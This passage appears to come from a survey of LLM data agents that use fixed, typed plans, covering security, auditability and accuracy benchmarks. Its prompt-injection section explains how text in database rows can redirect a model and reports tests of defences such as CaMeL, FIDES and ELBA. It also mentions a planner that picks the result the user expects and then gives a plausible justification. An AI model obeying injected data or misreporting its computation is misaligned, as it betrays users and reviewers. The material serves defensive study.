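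Traces may also contain customer data, passwords or confidential documents. Wang and colleagues suggest that protecting only the nodes, edges and their order may be enough to detect deletions without revealing what the nodes contain. An outside auditor could then establish that no step was missing, but would need access to the data to check the number, and a trace can record the wrong computation even when it is fully protected.

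## Fixing the plan before the model reads untrusted data

Many databases contain text that outsiders wrote, such as customer comments, product descriptions and emails. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in a customer comment as an instruction from its user. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone uses such text deliberately. In a database system, this typically happens when software copies unchecked rows into the model's prompt (*Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, 2025). *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists possible results, including unauthorised actions, leaked data and manipulated answers.

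### What the data can still change

Such text can do little in the running example, because the planner finishes the graph before the executor reads any rows. No model reads the customer table, so a comment in it is only another value. The comment cannot add an eighth node that deletes a table or sends an email.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this arrangement plan-then-execute. In their example, an assistant has to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Its plan is to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. Text in a calendar entry cannot add a third step, but it can change the body of the email. Similarly, anyone who can write to the revenue table can change which region wins by entering a false payment.

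If a model turns the result into a sentence for the user, it reads values from the data at that point. A region name from a fixed list is harmless, but a free-text value could distort the sentence. Software can avoid this by inserting the value into a prewritten sentence. The pattern also doesn't protect against instructions in the request itself, such as those in website text that a user pastes in.

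Plans that call a model at some of their nodes are more exposed to hostile text. For these, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest giving each document to a separate model call that has no tools and may return only a restricted output, such as yes or no. A hostile document can then falsify only its own result. BatchDAG's fan_out step puts several meeting transcripts into one call, so text in one could affect the findings about the others.

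The separation also removes useful feedback. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it to an agent that writes SQL and Python, the model never sees the rows its query returns, so it cannot judge whether they are enough to answer the question. GraphSeek's model needed such feedback to recover from its failed price search. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* objects that secure designs restrict agents to queries that developers predicted. This is true of the strictest designs, where the model picks from a list of prewritten queries, but a planner can still write a new graph for each question.

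### Labels on data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines a fixed plan with rules about where data may go. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts: a privileged model that writes the plan from the user's request, a quarantined model that processes untrusted text without access to tools, and an interpreter that tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. The policy is needed because a fixed plan alone would not stop the data from supplying a wrong recipient for an email.

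CaMeL's plans are programs in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python determines types only while a program runs, which makes it hard to check the flow of information in advance. A typed graph makes this easier because its edges already show which operation receives which data.

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, attaches two labels to each piece of data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define them as follows:

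- The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted". A value computed from both kinds is untrusted.
- The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one table and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a result computed from both.

Before a tool call with consequences, such as a payment, FIDES checks that no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it. Before a call that sends data out, it checks that every recipient may read the data. FIDES keeps untrusted values in named variables, which the planner can pass to a tool without seeing their contents. If the planner reads a variable's contents, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, which restricts what the agent may do next.

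The planner can also have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about a variable. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may allow the planner to act on it, although the answer may still be wrong.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks involving office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The basic planner in the table reads all data directly. The model was GPT-4o, and the completion rates come from runs without attacks:

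| System | Successful injections | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic planner, policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped every attack, but they made the basic planner much less useful because most of what it read blocked its later actions. Hiding values in variables recovered part of that loss. Some of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o handling variables badly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

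### Which tasks allow a fixed plan

According to Costa and colleagues, how much is lost by fixing the plan in advance depends largely on whether the task is data-independent, meaning that one sequence of actions solves it whatever the data contain. If S(d) is the set of action sequences that solve the task when the data are in state d, the task is data-independent when the sets S(d) for all possible d share at least one sequence.

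The running example meets this condition because the same seven operations find the top region whatever the payments are. A request to carry out the tasks in an email does not, because the agent has to read the email to know what to do. About 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks depend on the data like this, compared with 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks. None of the four groups consists of database analysis, so these completion rates are a weak guide to how much a fixed plan would reduce task completion there. Many questions with a defined measure can be planned without seeing the data, but an open request to find out why revenue fell cannot.

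A planner can handle some dependence on data by writing branches in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate desktop programs. Its planner writes every branch before the system looks at the screen. An average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the programs, the system kept 57% of the undefended agent's performance when it had five attempts at each task, and 28% with one attempt. False information on the screen could still send the agent down the wrong branch, but only to actions already in the plan.

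### Successors that let the planner look

Two systems from 2026 relax the strict separation. One is Prudentia, which Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built on FIDES and describe in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. They note that agents without such rules often ask a person to approve every consequential action, so they count the tasks an agent completes without any approval. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without approval, FIDES 50.1% and a basic agent 24.3%.

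Prudentia's planner is given the policies and can prompt the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. That approval is riskier than approving a single action, because any instruction hidden in the email becomes trusted too.

ELBA, the other system, has the model write short programs in Haskell, a language whose types can restrict what a program does as well as what data it accepts. A type checker rejects unsafe programs before they run, and further rules apply while they run. The model may read data and then write another program, but reading untrusted data reduces what that program may do. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4:

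| System | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 13 to 17 | 4 to 6 |
| ELBA | 14 to 18 | 8 to 10 |

ELBA completed more tasks with policies, but took about three times as long because it called the model more often. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports "comparable task performance" for CaMeL, but these results show a larger loss in performance.

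All four models resisted all 105 injection attempts in both systems, even without policies. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case in ELBA, in which the model that reads the data always obeys an injected instruction. Without policies, 16–42% of the injections succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none did, but the share of tasks completed fell from 67–76% to 40–48%. The policies therefore still work when a model is fooled, even though current models may resist the attacks in a published test.

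Types can also control where a reported fact comes from. In another test, ELBA's types restricted the agent's bibliography to entries fetched from a database of publications. None of its 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search. A data system could use the same method to enforce Kim and Ailamaki's evidence gate.

In all systems that use labels, the labels spread to everything computed from the labelled data, much like the provenance labels of Cheney and colleagues, and they only become stricter. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. In their simulations, how a system connected its agents and tools strongly affected how much usefulness it lost, but no design prevented the loss completely. In the running example, one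 untrusted comment column would make the joined table and the final answer untrusted if labels applied to whole tables. Labels on single columns would avoid this, because the average does not use the comments.

### The Isolation Principle

Fixing the plan early is also useful even when all the data are trustworthy. Dutta and Moharir's Isolation Principle is that a data agent should, by default, specify its computation before it sees any data values. Otherwise, a model can start with a vague plan, fill in the gaps after seeing the results, and give a plausible account of a computation it never committed to.

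A left join makes South the top region, and an inner join makes it North. If the user mentions that North had a strong quarter, a planner that has seen both results could choose the inner join because it gives the expected answer. The stored plan would look the same as one chosen for a good reason. A planner that has not seen the payments may still choose the wrong join, but it cannot base that choice on the result.

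The rule has to cover revisions too. A validator's error message about a missing parameter contains no data, so the planner can repair the plan without breaking the rule. A revision made after the executor has returned "South" could be influenced by that data, so a reviewer needs to know that it happened.

Dutta and Moharir did not test the principle separately. None of the three prompts in their experiment varied the model's access to data values. Only argument supports the principle until someone tests it directly, which would require controlling when result values reach the model.

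### When the planner needs to see values

The main objection is that a planner that cannot look at the data has to guess how the database stores it. *PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a question about late orders from customers in California. The schema does not show that the database stores the state as "CA", or that finding late orders requires comparing two dates. The paper attributes about two in five of the failures it studied to misreading the database.

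Their system lets the model run up to five small queries before it writes the final one. With GPT-4o, it answered 65.1% of the BIRD questions, compared with 52.2% for the model alone. The system also checks the final query against fixed rules and repairs it, so the small queries account for only part of the gain. Even a much stronger model cannot determine from a column's name alone which of two codes a company uses.

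One compromise is to give the planner the schema and values that a person has checked. The lists of permitted values in Montana and colleagues' data contracts could supply these values. Someone has to keep the lists up to date, and they do not help with free text.

A system could also let the planner query only columns that outsiders cannot write to, such as status codes filled by the organisation's own software. Showing only a few rows is weaker protection, because a single row can contain an instruction. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) shows its model three rows by default when the model evaluates a result, which limits cost and exposure.

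Dutta and Moharir accept that some work requires looking at values, such as finding outliers or removing duplicates. In those cases, they want the record to include why the model needed access, what access it received and how the plan changed. For the running example, an entry could look like this:

```json
{
  "reason": "find how the status column is coded",
  "query": "SELECT DISTINCT status FROM customers",
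  "returned": ["active"],
  "plan_change": "filter value changed from 'Active' to 'active'"
}
```

A reviewer can see that this change corrects a spelling. An entry would need a much better reason if it changed the join from left to inner after a query had returned each region's average. The record shows such changes but does not prevent prompt injection, so the limits on which columns the planner may read still matter.

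### Access rights and cost limits

A fixed plan can still contain a harmful operation if the planner wrote one by mistake, so the database needs its own protection. *SQL Query Engine* opens a read-only connection, so the database rejects any command that would change data. *AgentNLQ* (2026) instead blocks a list of commands, including insert, update, delete and drop. The read-only connection is safer because it does not depend on a complete list. A plan that stores intermediate tables, as some of *PlanCompiler*'s do, would need a separate place to write them.

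A plan should run with the permissions of the person who asks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, warn that an agent may connect through a shared account with wider rights than its current user has. A well-formed plan could then show an employee salaries they are not allowed to see. If the executor uses the employee's own rights, the database refuses the query whatever the plan contains. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends using information-flow labels in addition to such minimal access rights.

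Queries also need a limit on how much work they do, because a valid query can join or scan very large tables, and a model cannot easily estimate the work in advance. *SQL Query Engine* returns at most 50 rows by default. That protects the software that receives the result, but the database may still read millions of rows to produce one average, so it also needs a limit on running time or on the amount of data it reads. A row limit should apply only at the end of a plan. If the executor cut the revenue table to 50 rows before the join, the plan would still return a region, but the averages behind it would leave out most of the payments.

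## Does a structured plan give more correct answers?

A controlled test of whether structured plans make answers more accurate would give one model the same questions and the same information about the data, change only how the model writes the computation, and compare the results with known answers. Most published comparisons change more than that or don't fully check the results. Their findings also conflict, with structured systems doing far better than free code or SQL in some tests, slightly better in one and worse in another.

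### PlanCompiler against free code

The evaluation in *PlanCompiler* (April 2026) uses 300 tasks in six sets of 50. A typical task is to read a file, filter its rows, store them in a database, query them and export the result. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, wrote the plans. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received only the task description and wrote Python. Each system attempted every task three times, and a task counted as solved only if all three attempts succeeded.

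| Set | Typed plans | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3–5 operations | 50 | 38 | 30 |
| B: 5–8 operations | 50 | 36 | 23 |
| C: 8–10 operations | 44 | 34 | 27 |
| D: 10 or more operations | 48 | 38 | 36 |
| E: missing values, types and column names | 44 | 20 | 26 |
| F: data stored in SQL and read back | 42 | 36 | 45 |
| All 300 tasks | 278 | 202 | 187 |

GPT-4o-mini scored highest overall when it wrote plans, beating two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and Claude, although Claude did better on set F. The plans cost $0.36 for the whole benchmark, compared with $2.14 for GPT-4.1 and $18.39 for Claude. But GPT-4o-mini never wrote free code for the same tasks, so how much the plans contributed is unknown.

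The developer built the tasks around his own registry, so its operations were enough to solve each one. Real users also ask for things that no registry entry covers. On those requests the planner would fail, while freely written code might still work. The test software also repaired malformed edges in the plans before checking them, but it did not repair the Python programs.

The success criteria mostly checked whether a file existed, whether it had a certain column, how many rows it had and whether a column was sorted. A few checked for certain text in the program's output. A program that wrote wrong totals into the expected column could therefore pass. In the running example, a plan that compared total revenue instead of average revenue would probably have passed too.

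Column names accounted for much of the planner's lead over GPT-4.1. About 45% of GPT-4.1's 98 failures came from calling a column of counts "occurrences", "frequency" or something similar when the test required "count". The registry's own operation always uses the required name. If the benchmark had accepted other names, GPT-4.1 would have solved about 246 tasks. The planner had 13 failures of the same kind and would have solved 291, so its lead would have been about 45 tasks instead of 76.

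Some of Claude's failures also depended on the benchmark's requirements. When a task called for validating data, Claude tended to write a program that stopped with an error if the test file broke a rule, but the benchmark required the program to carry on. An analyst might reasonably prefer either behaviour.

The three-attempt rule favoured consistent systems. GPT-4.1 solved 42 tasks of set F in one run, matching the planner's 42, and 38 in another, with the same prompts and a temperature of zero. Its official score of 36 counts only the tasks it solved every time. Consistency is worth rewarding, but part of the gap between GPT-4.1 and the planner on this set comes from variation between runs.

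Nine of the planner's 22 failures were the type mismatches that the validator rejected. The other 13 were the counts written in the free SQL field, which passed every check and ran without an error. The validator could not check the contents of that field, so a wrong filter there would also have gone through.

### Four designs with one model

*SemPlan* (Teixeira, 2026) came closer to a controlled test. It compared four designs on 1,200 cases about an invented company, using the same model, database and questions for each. In the first, the model wrote SQL. In the second, it called typed tools for operations such as ranking or comparing periods. In the third, it wrote a structured request listing metrics, filters and dates, which software turned into SQL. The fourth added a record of earlier turns in the conversation and more detailed rules for asking the user to clarify. The model in the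 first design also received the relevant metric definitions, so it did not obviously lack information.

| Design | Scored correct | Cases answered with data | "Unsafe or invalid" | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct SQL | 22.25% (267) | 292 | 31.00% | 21.42% |
| Typed tools | 22.58% (271) | 210 | 62.25% | 1.83% |
| Structured requests | 25.67% (308) | 194 | 60.58% | 1.58% |
| Requests with clarification | 24.25% (291) | 194 | 64.08% | 0.17% |

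Structured requests passed 3.4 percentage points more of the cases than direct SQL did (95% interval 1.9 to 5.0). The gain is probably not due to chance, but it is small. All four designs failed about three-quarters of the cases, though the test was harder than ordinary use because it included 200 adversarial requests and 200 follow-up questions.

The score also counts both correct data and correct responses that returned no data. Structured requests were scored correct in 308 cases but returned data in only 194. At least 114 cases were therefore scored correct without returning data, presumably because the right response was to refuse or ask a question. Direct SQL returned data in 292 cases and refused 536 times. Some of its 267 correct cases may also be refusals, so the published totals do not show which design gave more correct figures.

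In every design, the "unsafe or invalid" rate equals the share of cases that ended in an error. Of the 2,615 errors across the four designs, 1,402 happened when software ran the request, 845 were outputs in the wrong format, 287 were policy violations that the system blocked, and the rest involved unknown names or faulty settings. The higher rates for the structured designs therefore mean that their requests failed more often, and are weak evidence that these designs let more dangerous queries through.

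Teixeira limited each output to 1,200 tokens, which could have caused some of the format errors by cutting outputs short, but the limit is unlikely to explain most of them. The 6,000 runs, including repeats, had 1,051 format errors and produced about 1.54 million output tokens. If every output with a format error had reached the limit, the others would have averaged only 57 tokens, too few for most queries.

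Teixeira ran 150 of the cases three times to measure repeatability. The verdict was the same all three times in 98.67% of cases for structured requests, 98.00% for both direct SQL and requests with clarification, and 92.00% for typed tools. A case that was wrong all three times also counts as repeatable, so a high rate is weak evidence of quality.

The extra rules for clarification did not help. In 84 ambiguous cases, the decision about whether to ask was correct 27.38% of the time with structured requests, 26.19% with typed tools, and only 8.33% with the design that had extra rules. Direct SQL scored zero because its output format allowed only a query or a refusal. Direct SQL was best at keeping track of the conversation in follow-up questions, with 20% correct compared with 14% for structured requests.

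The advantage of structured requests appeared almost entirely in English, where they scored 31.00% against 24.67% for direct SQL. In Brazilian Portuguese the scores were 20.33% and 19.83%. Teixeira treats the split by language as exploratory. He tested one model at a low reasoning setting, so the designs might rank differently with a stronger model.

### BatchDAG's graphs and answers

Walia, who works at the company that sells BatchDAG, tested the planner and the answers separately. The planner received 100 questions three times each. Errors in the model's service caused 42 of the 300 calls to fail. The other 258 calls returned plans, of which 255 (98.8%) were valid. The three invalid plans named columns that did not exist.

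The system correctly answered 12 of 13 questions with known answers. The one wrong answer was the count of 128, which should have been 108. That plan was valid and its query ran, so the 98.8% does not measure this kind of error. No other system was tested on these 13 questions, so it is unknown whether a model writing SQL directly would have done as well.

Walia compared systems on 12 questions about meeting transcripts, with GPT-5.1 grading the answers from 1 to 5. BatchDAG averaged 3.74, compared with 3.25 for a pipeline that experts had designed for such questions and 3.09 for an agent that chose each step after seeing the previous one. Only BatchDAG's lead over the agent was statistically significant. BatchDAG also cited evidence from the transcripts in 77% of cases, compared with 46% for the pipeline and 60% for the agent.

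The grades may be unreliable. The production version of BatchDAG scored only 2.42 on the same 12 questions in another experiment, which compared passing rows of data between steps with passing prose summaries. The version that passed rows made 10.9 unsupported claims per question and the version that passed prose made 14.9, but with so few questions the difference could be chance. Walia describes the system as "not primarily an accuracy improvement". Its purpose is to replace many hand-built pipelines with one planner.

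### Better structure or better information?

Two other comparisons found large gains from structure. In Ai's test on an insurance database, the system that chose from governed options answered 37 of 38 questions correctly in all three runs, while a model writing SQL did so for 21. Ai had excluded six other questions after seeing the systems' outputs, mostly because of faults in the reference queries. With those included, the scores were 38 and 22 out of 44. The model writing SQL answered 31 of the 38 correctly at least once, so some of its failures were due to inconsistency.

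*Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026) compares a semantic layer with direct SQL on 11 questions about the same insurance data, each run 20 times. Ganz and Perigaud work at dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer. On the original tables, the layer always answered eight questions correctly and returned an error for the other three, which needed longer chains of joins than it supported. Direct SQL answered those three correctly 70% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and every time with GPT-5.3 Codex, and scored 64.5% across all 11 questions. When direct SQL was wrong, its result looked like a plausible answer rather than an error. After Ganz and Perigaud reorganised the data into clearer tables, the layer scored 98.2% to 100%, depending on the model, and direct SQL scored 84.1% to 90.0%. The clearer tables alone therefore raised direct SQL's score by 19.6 to 25.5 points.

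Giving a model written information can have a similar effect. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* tested three models that wrote SQL freely to answer 100 questions about a retailer. With only the schema, they scored between 45.5% and 50.5%. With a four-kilobyte document that defined the business terms and explained how the data were stored, they scored between 67.7% and 68.7%. The researchers work at Cube, another vendor of semantic layers, but the layer in this test was only a text document. Ai's planner had such definitions and the model it was compared with did not, so much of its lead may come from them.

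Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, separated the two effects directly. They studied the agent, described earlier, that sends structured requests to a compiler and then writes the final SQL itself. The compiler does two things for this agent. It turns requests into SQL, and that SQL reveals the real names of tables and columns, which the agent has no other permitted way to see. The researchers replaced the compiler with a simple lookup that returned the same names and compiled nothing. They also tested the agent with neither:

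| Model and database system | With compiler | With lookup | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite | 80.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, BigQuery | 64.8% | 83.1% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SQLite | 59.5% | 64.2% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, BigQuery | 45.0% | 57.9% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite, meaningless names | 79.0% | 87.4% | 22.2% |

The total effect of removing the compiler splits into two parts:

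```
(compiler - neither) = (compiler - lookup) + (lookup - neither)
```

For Gemini on BigQuery, this gives 6.6 = −18.3 + 24.9 percentage points. Seeing the names added 24.9 points, and having to get them through the compiler subtracted 18.3. Someone who only removed the compiler would have measured a 6.6-point gain from having it and might have kept it for the wrong reason. The lookup beat the compiler in all eight settings that Khoeurn and colleagues tested, and the difference was statistically significant in six.

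The compiler hindered the agent on a question about which port in a US state lay most often within the winds of named storms. The question needed three tables, which the compiler could not join. The compiler rejected one request and silently dropped the filter on states from the next. The agent never learned the name of the states table and failed. With the lookup, the agent got all the names in one call and wrote the query itself.

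Three of the four researchers had built this agent, so they had no obvious reason to look for a result against their own compiler. But that compiler could follow only one join at a time, and about one in seven of the BigQuery metrics failed to compile. The agent also seldom used the compiler's output. On BigQuery, Gemini built its final query on compiled SQL in only about 10 of 197 tasks per run. Of those queries, 97% were correct, though they may have been for the easy tasks. The experiment is good evidence against routing a model's exploration through a weak compiler, but much weaker evidence about Ai's design, in which the compiler writes the final query and covers the questions people ask.

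This may be why the comparisons disagree. Ai and Teixeira both used the model GPT-5.6 Luna with structured requests, but Ai's system succeeded in 99% of runs on its questions and Teixeira's in 26% of runs on its own. Some of that difference comes from the questions. The rest probably depends more on whether the registry, the definitions and the compiler fit what users ask than on whether the output is structured.

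### The argument from stronger models

In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation tend to overtake systems into which people have built their own knowledge. He called this the bitter lesson of AI research. Patel, Jha and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Stanford apply it to data agents in *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (2026). They compared specialised data agents with Codex, a general coding agent that can run commands and write any program. They used three OpenAI models from 2025 and 2026 and two sets of difficult questions.

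With GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest of the three models, the general agent was clearly more accurate on both sets. One of the agents it beat, DeepEye, resembles the systems in this field because it writes a workflow for the analysis before running and repairing it. With the older o3, a specialised agent did better than the general agent on one of the sets. On the other set, the general agent's accuracy rose by more than 35 percentage points between o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it took about a quarter as many steps per question.

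More than 60% of the remaining failures came from misreading the task, using the wrong table or metric, or confusing entities and the keys that join them. This share is approximate because GPT-5.6 Sol itself sorted the failures. A validator is good at finding unknown operations, missing parameters and mismatched types, but strong models make fewer of these errors and can often fix them after an error message. Many of the errors they still make would pass a validator, as the count of 128 did.

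Patel and colleagues found that giving the model information worked better. They had it write about 2.5 kilobytes of advice for itself from 12 worked questions, which raised its accuracy on 42 new questions by 19 points. A 162-kilobyte description of the databases lowered accuracy slightly. If short notes can help this much, an organisation may get more correct answers by writing down what its data mean than by building a registry and a compiler. It also wouldn't have to extend the registry whenever someone asks a new kind of question.

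The older comparisons show the same pattern. On Ganz and Perigaud's 11 questions and the original tables, the semantic layer scored 28 points higher than direct SQL in 2023 and 8 points higher in 2026. The gap narrowed mostly because models got better at SQL, while the layer still could not answer three of the questions.

The argument has gaps, though. The code for the other specialised agent is not fully public, so Patel and colleagues built an approximation that wrote one query and revised it once. Neither of the agents they beat combined a closed registry with a validator like the ones described here. dbt's layer was also still 38 to 49 points ahead of direct SQL in 2026 on the eight questions it could answer from the original tables. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (April 2026) found that coding agents did not yet generalise to complex business workflows, and predicted that guardrails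 would remain important in the near term. But those tests came before GPT-5.6 Sol, and the paper also predicts that general methods will win eventually.

A team has little reason to expect more accurate answers from a typed graph if it has a current language model, good notes on its data and no need to restrict or explain the computation.

### Accuracy and auditability as separate aims

Many organisations need to restrict or explain the computation behind an answer, and a more accurate model doesn't remove that need. A bank, for example, may have to show a regulator how it computed a figure even if the figure was correct.

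Some guarantees also do not depend on how good the model is. *GROUND* (2026) separates properties that software enforces from those that rely on a model's judgment. The enforced properties held equally across models and runs. Recognising that a metric was undefined, or deciding to ask the user, still varied with the model.

A coding agent's work can also be audited, up to a point, because an organisation can store the program and its data and rerun the program later. A typed plan adds limits and checks, and its named steps are shorter than a script. The shorter length helps less if the plan contains a field for free-form SQL, because a reviewer then has to read code anyway.

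Systems with these benefits often answer fewer questions. Ganz and Perigaud recommend a semantic layer for figures that go to a board or an auditor and direct SQL for exploration. That advice suits their employer, but it also fits the evidence. When a wrong figure would have serious consequences, a system that refuses three questions in 11 may be better than one that answers all of them and is sometimes wrong. For an analyst who is looking for ideas and will check the promising ones, refusals are a bigger problem than errors.

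The two approaches can be combined. Khoeurn and colleagues suggest giving the model a way to look up what columns mean and letting it write SQL. A stricter system could use the same lookup but still require a typed plan at the end. Patel and colleagues' approach would also leave an organisation with something to inspect, because they want people to be able to audit and edit the notes their agents rely on.

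How much a typed plan helps an auditor depends on whether people find a wrong join or a missing filter more often, or faster, in a plan than in a script. That would have to be tested with reviewers, and the comparisons above measured only the systems' answers.

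## Valid graphs that answer the wrong question

A validator reads three things: the graph G, the registry R and the database schema S. It does not read the user's intention I, but whether the plan fits the request depends on that intention:

```
validity = V(G, R, S)
fit      = F(G, I)
```

The validator accepts every well-formed graph, including those that don't fit the request. Giving it the wording of the request as well would not always help, because two users can type the same question when one wants to count customers without revenue and the other wants to exclude them. Any single graph would be wrong for one of the users, but the validator would return the same result for both.

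*NormCode* (2025), which describes a language for auditable plans, acknowledges that "compilation validates structure, not intent". In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), 42,127 of 45,246 candidate workflows (93%) passed the structural checks. One of the paper's examples connects the same steps in two valid ways, only one of which is a correct plan.

Models now write valid queries far more reliably than correct ones. *TAHOE* (Chen, Song and Li, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 113 difficult questions, with and without hints drawn from earlier mistakes. The hints raised the share of queries that ran on the database from 96.2% to 100%, and the share that returned the right data from 62.0% to 79.4%. The gain in correct answers was smaller on questions that the hints were not drawn from.

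Passing a check reveals little when models rarely fail it. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, built a score that includes checks on whether every table exists and whether joined columns share most of their values. These checks caught every such error the researchers planted. But GPT-5.1 rarely made these errors on its own on the BIRD questions, so nearly every answer passed, and dropping the checks barely changed how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones. The *PlanCompiler* validator also missed the 13 tasks that ran without an error but still failed.

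### Adding a statement of intent

The argument does not apply to a check that also uses a separate statement of what the user wants. *Lean4Agent* (2026) describes such checks for agent workflows. Each step has a contract that lists the conditions that must hold before it runs and those it should establish. In the running example, someone could require every active customer to appear in the joined table. An inner join can drop customers, so a validator could reject it before the plan runs.

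The statement of intent must be right. A workflow that passes in *Lean4Agent* is sound only relative to the stated conditions and assumptions. As with data contracts, a planner that writes both the plan and the contract can repeat the same misreading in both. For example, a contract mistakenly written for paying customers only would accept the inner join.

A designer can also make one of the two graphs impossible to write. If the registry's only join kept every customer, no well-formed plan could contain an inner join, but the designer would have made that choice for every user, including those who wanted only paying customers. According to Xu and colleagues, builders of semantic layers settle the choices they foresee, such as the formula of a metric. Other choices must be made for each request, such as how to treat ties or which rows a ratio includes.

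### The same graph with two joins

In the running example, the two plans differ in one word, the value of the join's "how" parameter:

| Customer | Region | Revenue after a left join | Revenue after an inner join |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | North | 100 | 100 |
| N2 | North | null | no row |
| S1 | South | 80 | 80 |
| S2 | South | 70 | 70 |

That word changes the number of customers in North, and with it the answer:

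| | Left join | Inner join |
|---|---|---|
| North | 100 / 2 = 50 | 100 / 1 = 100 |
| South | 150 / 2 = 75 | 150 / 2 = 75 |
| Answer | South | North |
| Nodes and edges | 7 and 6 | 7 and 6 |
| Types match | yes | yes |
| Acyclic | yes | yes |
| Same answer on replay | yes | yes |

The wording favours the left join, because N2 is an active customer. But an analyst studying how much buyers spend might mean only the customers who bought something. Neither the graph nor the schema shows which meaning the analyst intends.

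If the average is computed in SQL, a left join alone doesn't ensure that customers without revenue are counted. After the join, `COUNT(DISTINCT c.customer)` uses customer numbers from the customer table and counts two in North. `COUNT(DISTINCT r.customer)` uses those from the revenue table. N2 has no row there, so the join gives it a null, which SQL doesn't count, and the result is one. A reviewer who checked only for a left join would approve both queries, although the second returns North.

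The two joins can also agree at first. If N2 had paid 60 last quarter, both would have given 80 for North, and their answers would have differed only in a later quarter when some active customer bought nothing.

Choices about which records to include have changed published figures. Xu and colleagues cite a comparison of four methods for measuring hospital mortality. All four were applied to the same 2.5 million discharge records, but the share of records included ranged from 28% to 95%, depending on the method. Of 28 hospitals with higher-than-expected mortality by one method, 12 had lower-than-expected mortality by another.

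### Four causes

A well-formed plan can miss the user's intention for at least four reasons:

| Cause | In the running example |
|---|---|
| Misread request | The planner compares total revenue instead of average revenue |
| Misread database | The planner filters by a status column that staff stopped updating years ago |
| Open request | The planner drops N2, and the user wanted N2 counted |
| False premise | The user asks about "large customers", but the database does not record size, so the planner picks customers with high revenue |

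The help needed depends on the cause of the error. Someone who knows only the request can spot a plan that computes a total instead of an average, but spotting a plan that misreads the database requires knowing the data. If the request has more than one reasonable reading, no plan is right until the user chooses one. No plan can answer a question as asked if it rests on a false premise.

Tian and Zhang used GPT-4o to sort the failures of six models on BIRD into three groups. Misreading the database accounted for 41.3% of failures, misreading the question for 24.8%, and synthesis errors, where the model understood both but wrote the wrong SQL, for 33.9%. The researchers checked 100 cases and found that GPT-4o had sorted 88% of them correctly. The scheme has no group for open requests, which have more than one valid interpretation, so it may count some valid interpretations as misreadings because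 the benchmark uses a different one.

Those models were old or small, and the share of synthesis errors is probably lower now. Xu and colleagues gave four newer models 100 BIRD questions in two forms. The models answered 49% to 74% correctly with the original wording, and 96% to 100% correctly when software replaced it with an exact description of the reference query in words. The description also supplies column names and the form of the output, so the gap does not measure ambiguity alone. But it shows that these models could write nearly all the queries when given an exact description.

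A misread database can be hard to notice because the query still runs without an error. Venkat and Anjali give the illustrative case of a user who asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. A reasonable query counts the rows whose location column names the state, and returns 2. The true answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column and now records the state in the first characters of each site's identifier. The query raises no error because the column exists, the types match and the count is arithmetically correct.

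### Requests with a false premise

In *PremiseSQL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models detect when a request has no sound answer. They took 1,800 requests from BIRD and Spider, another set of text-to-SQL questions, and made a flawed version of each. Some contradict themselves or ask for data that the database lacks. Others are ambiguous, such as a request for the "person with id 5" when the database has no table of persons. One response to that request treated "person" as "actor" without saying so.

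Sixteen models received both versions with three kinds of instruction:

| Instruction | Flaws detected | Originals for which the model wrote SQL | Originals judged valid |
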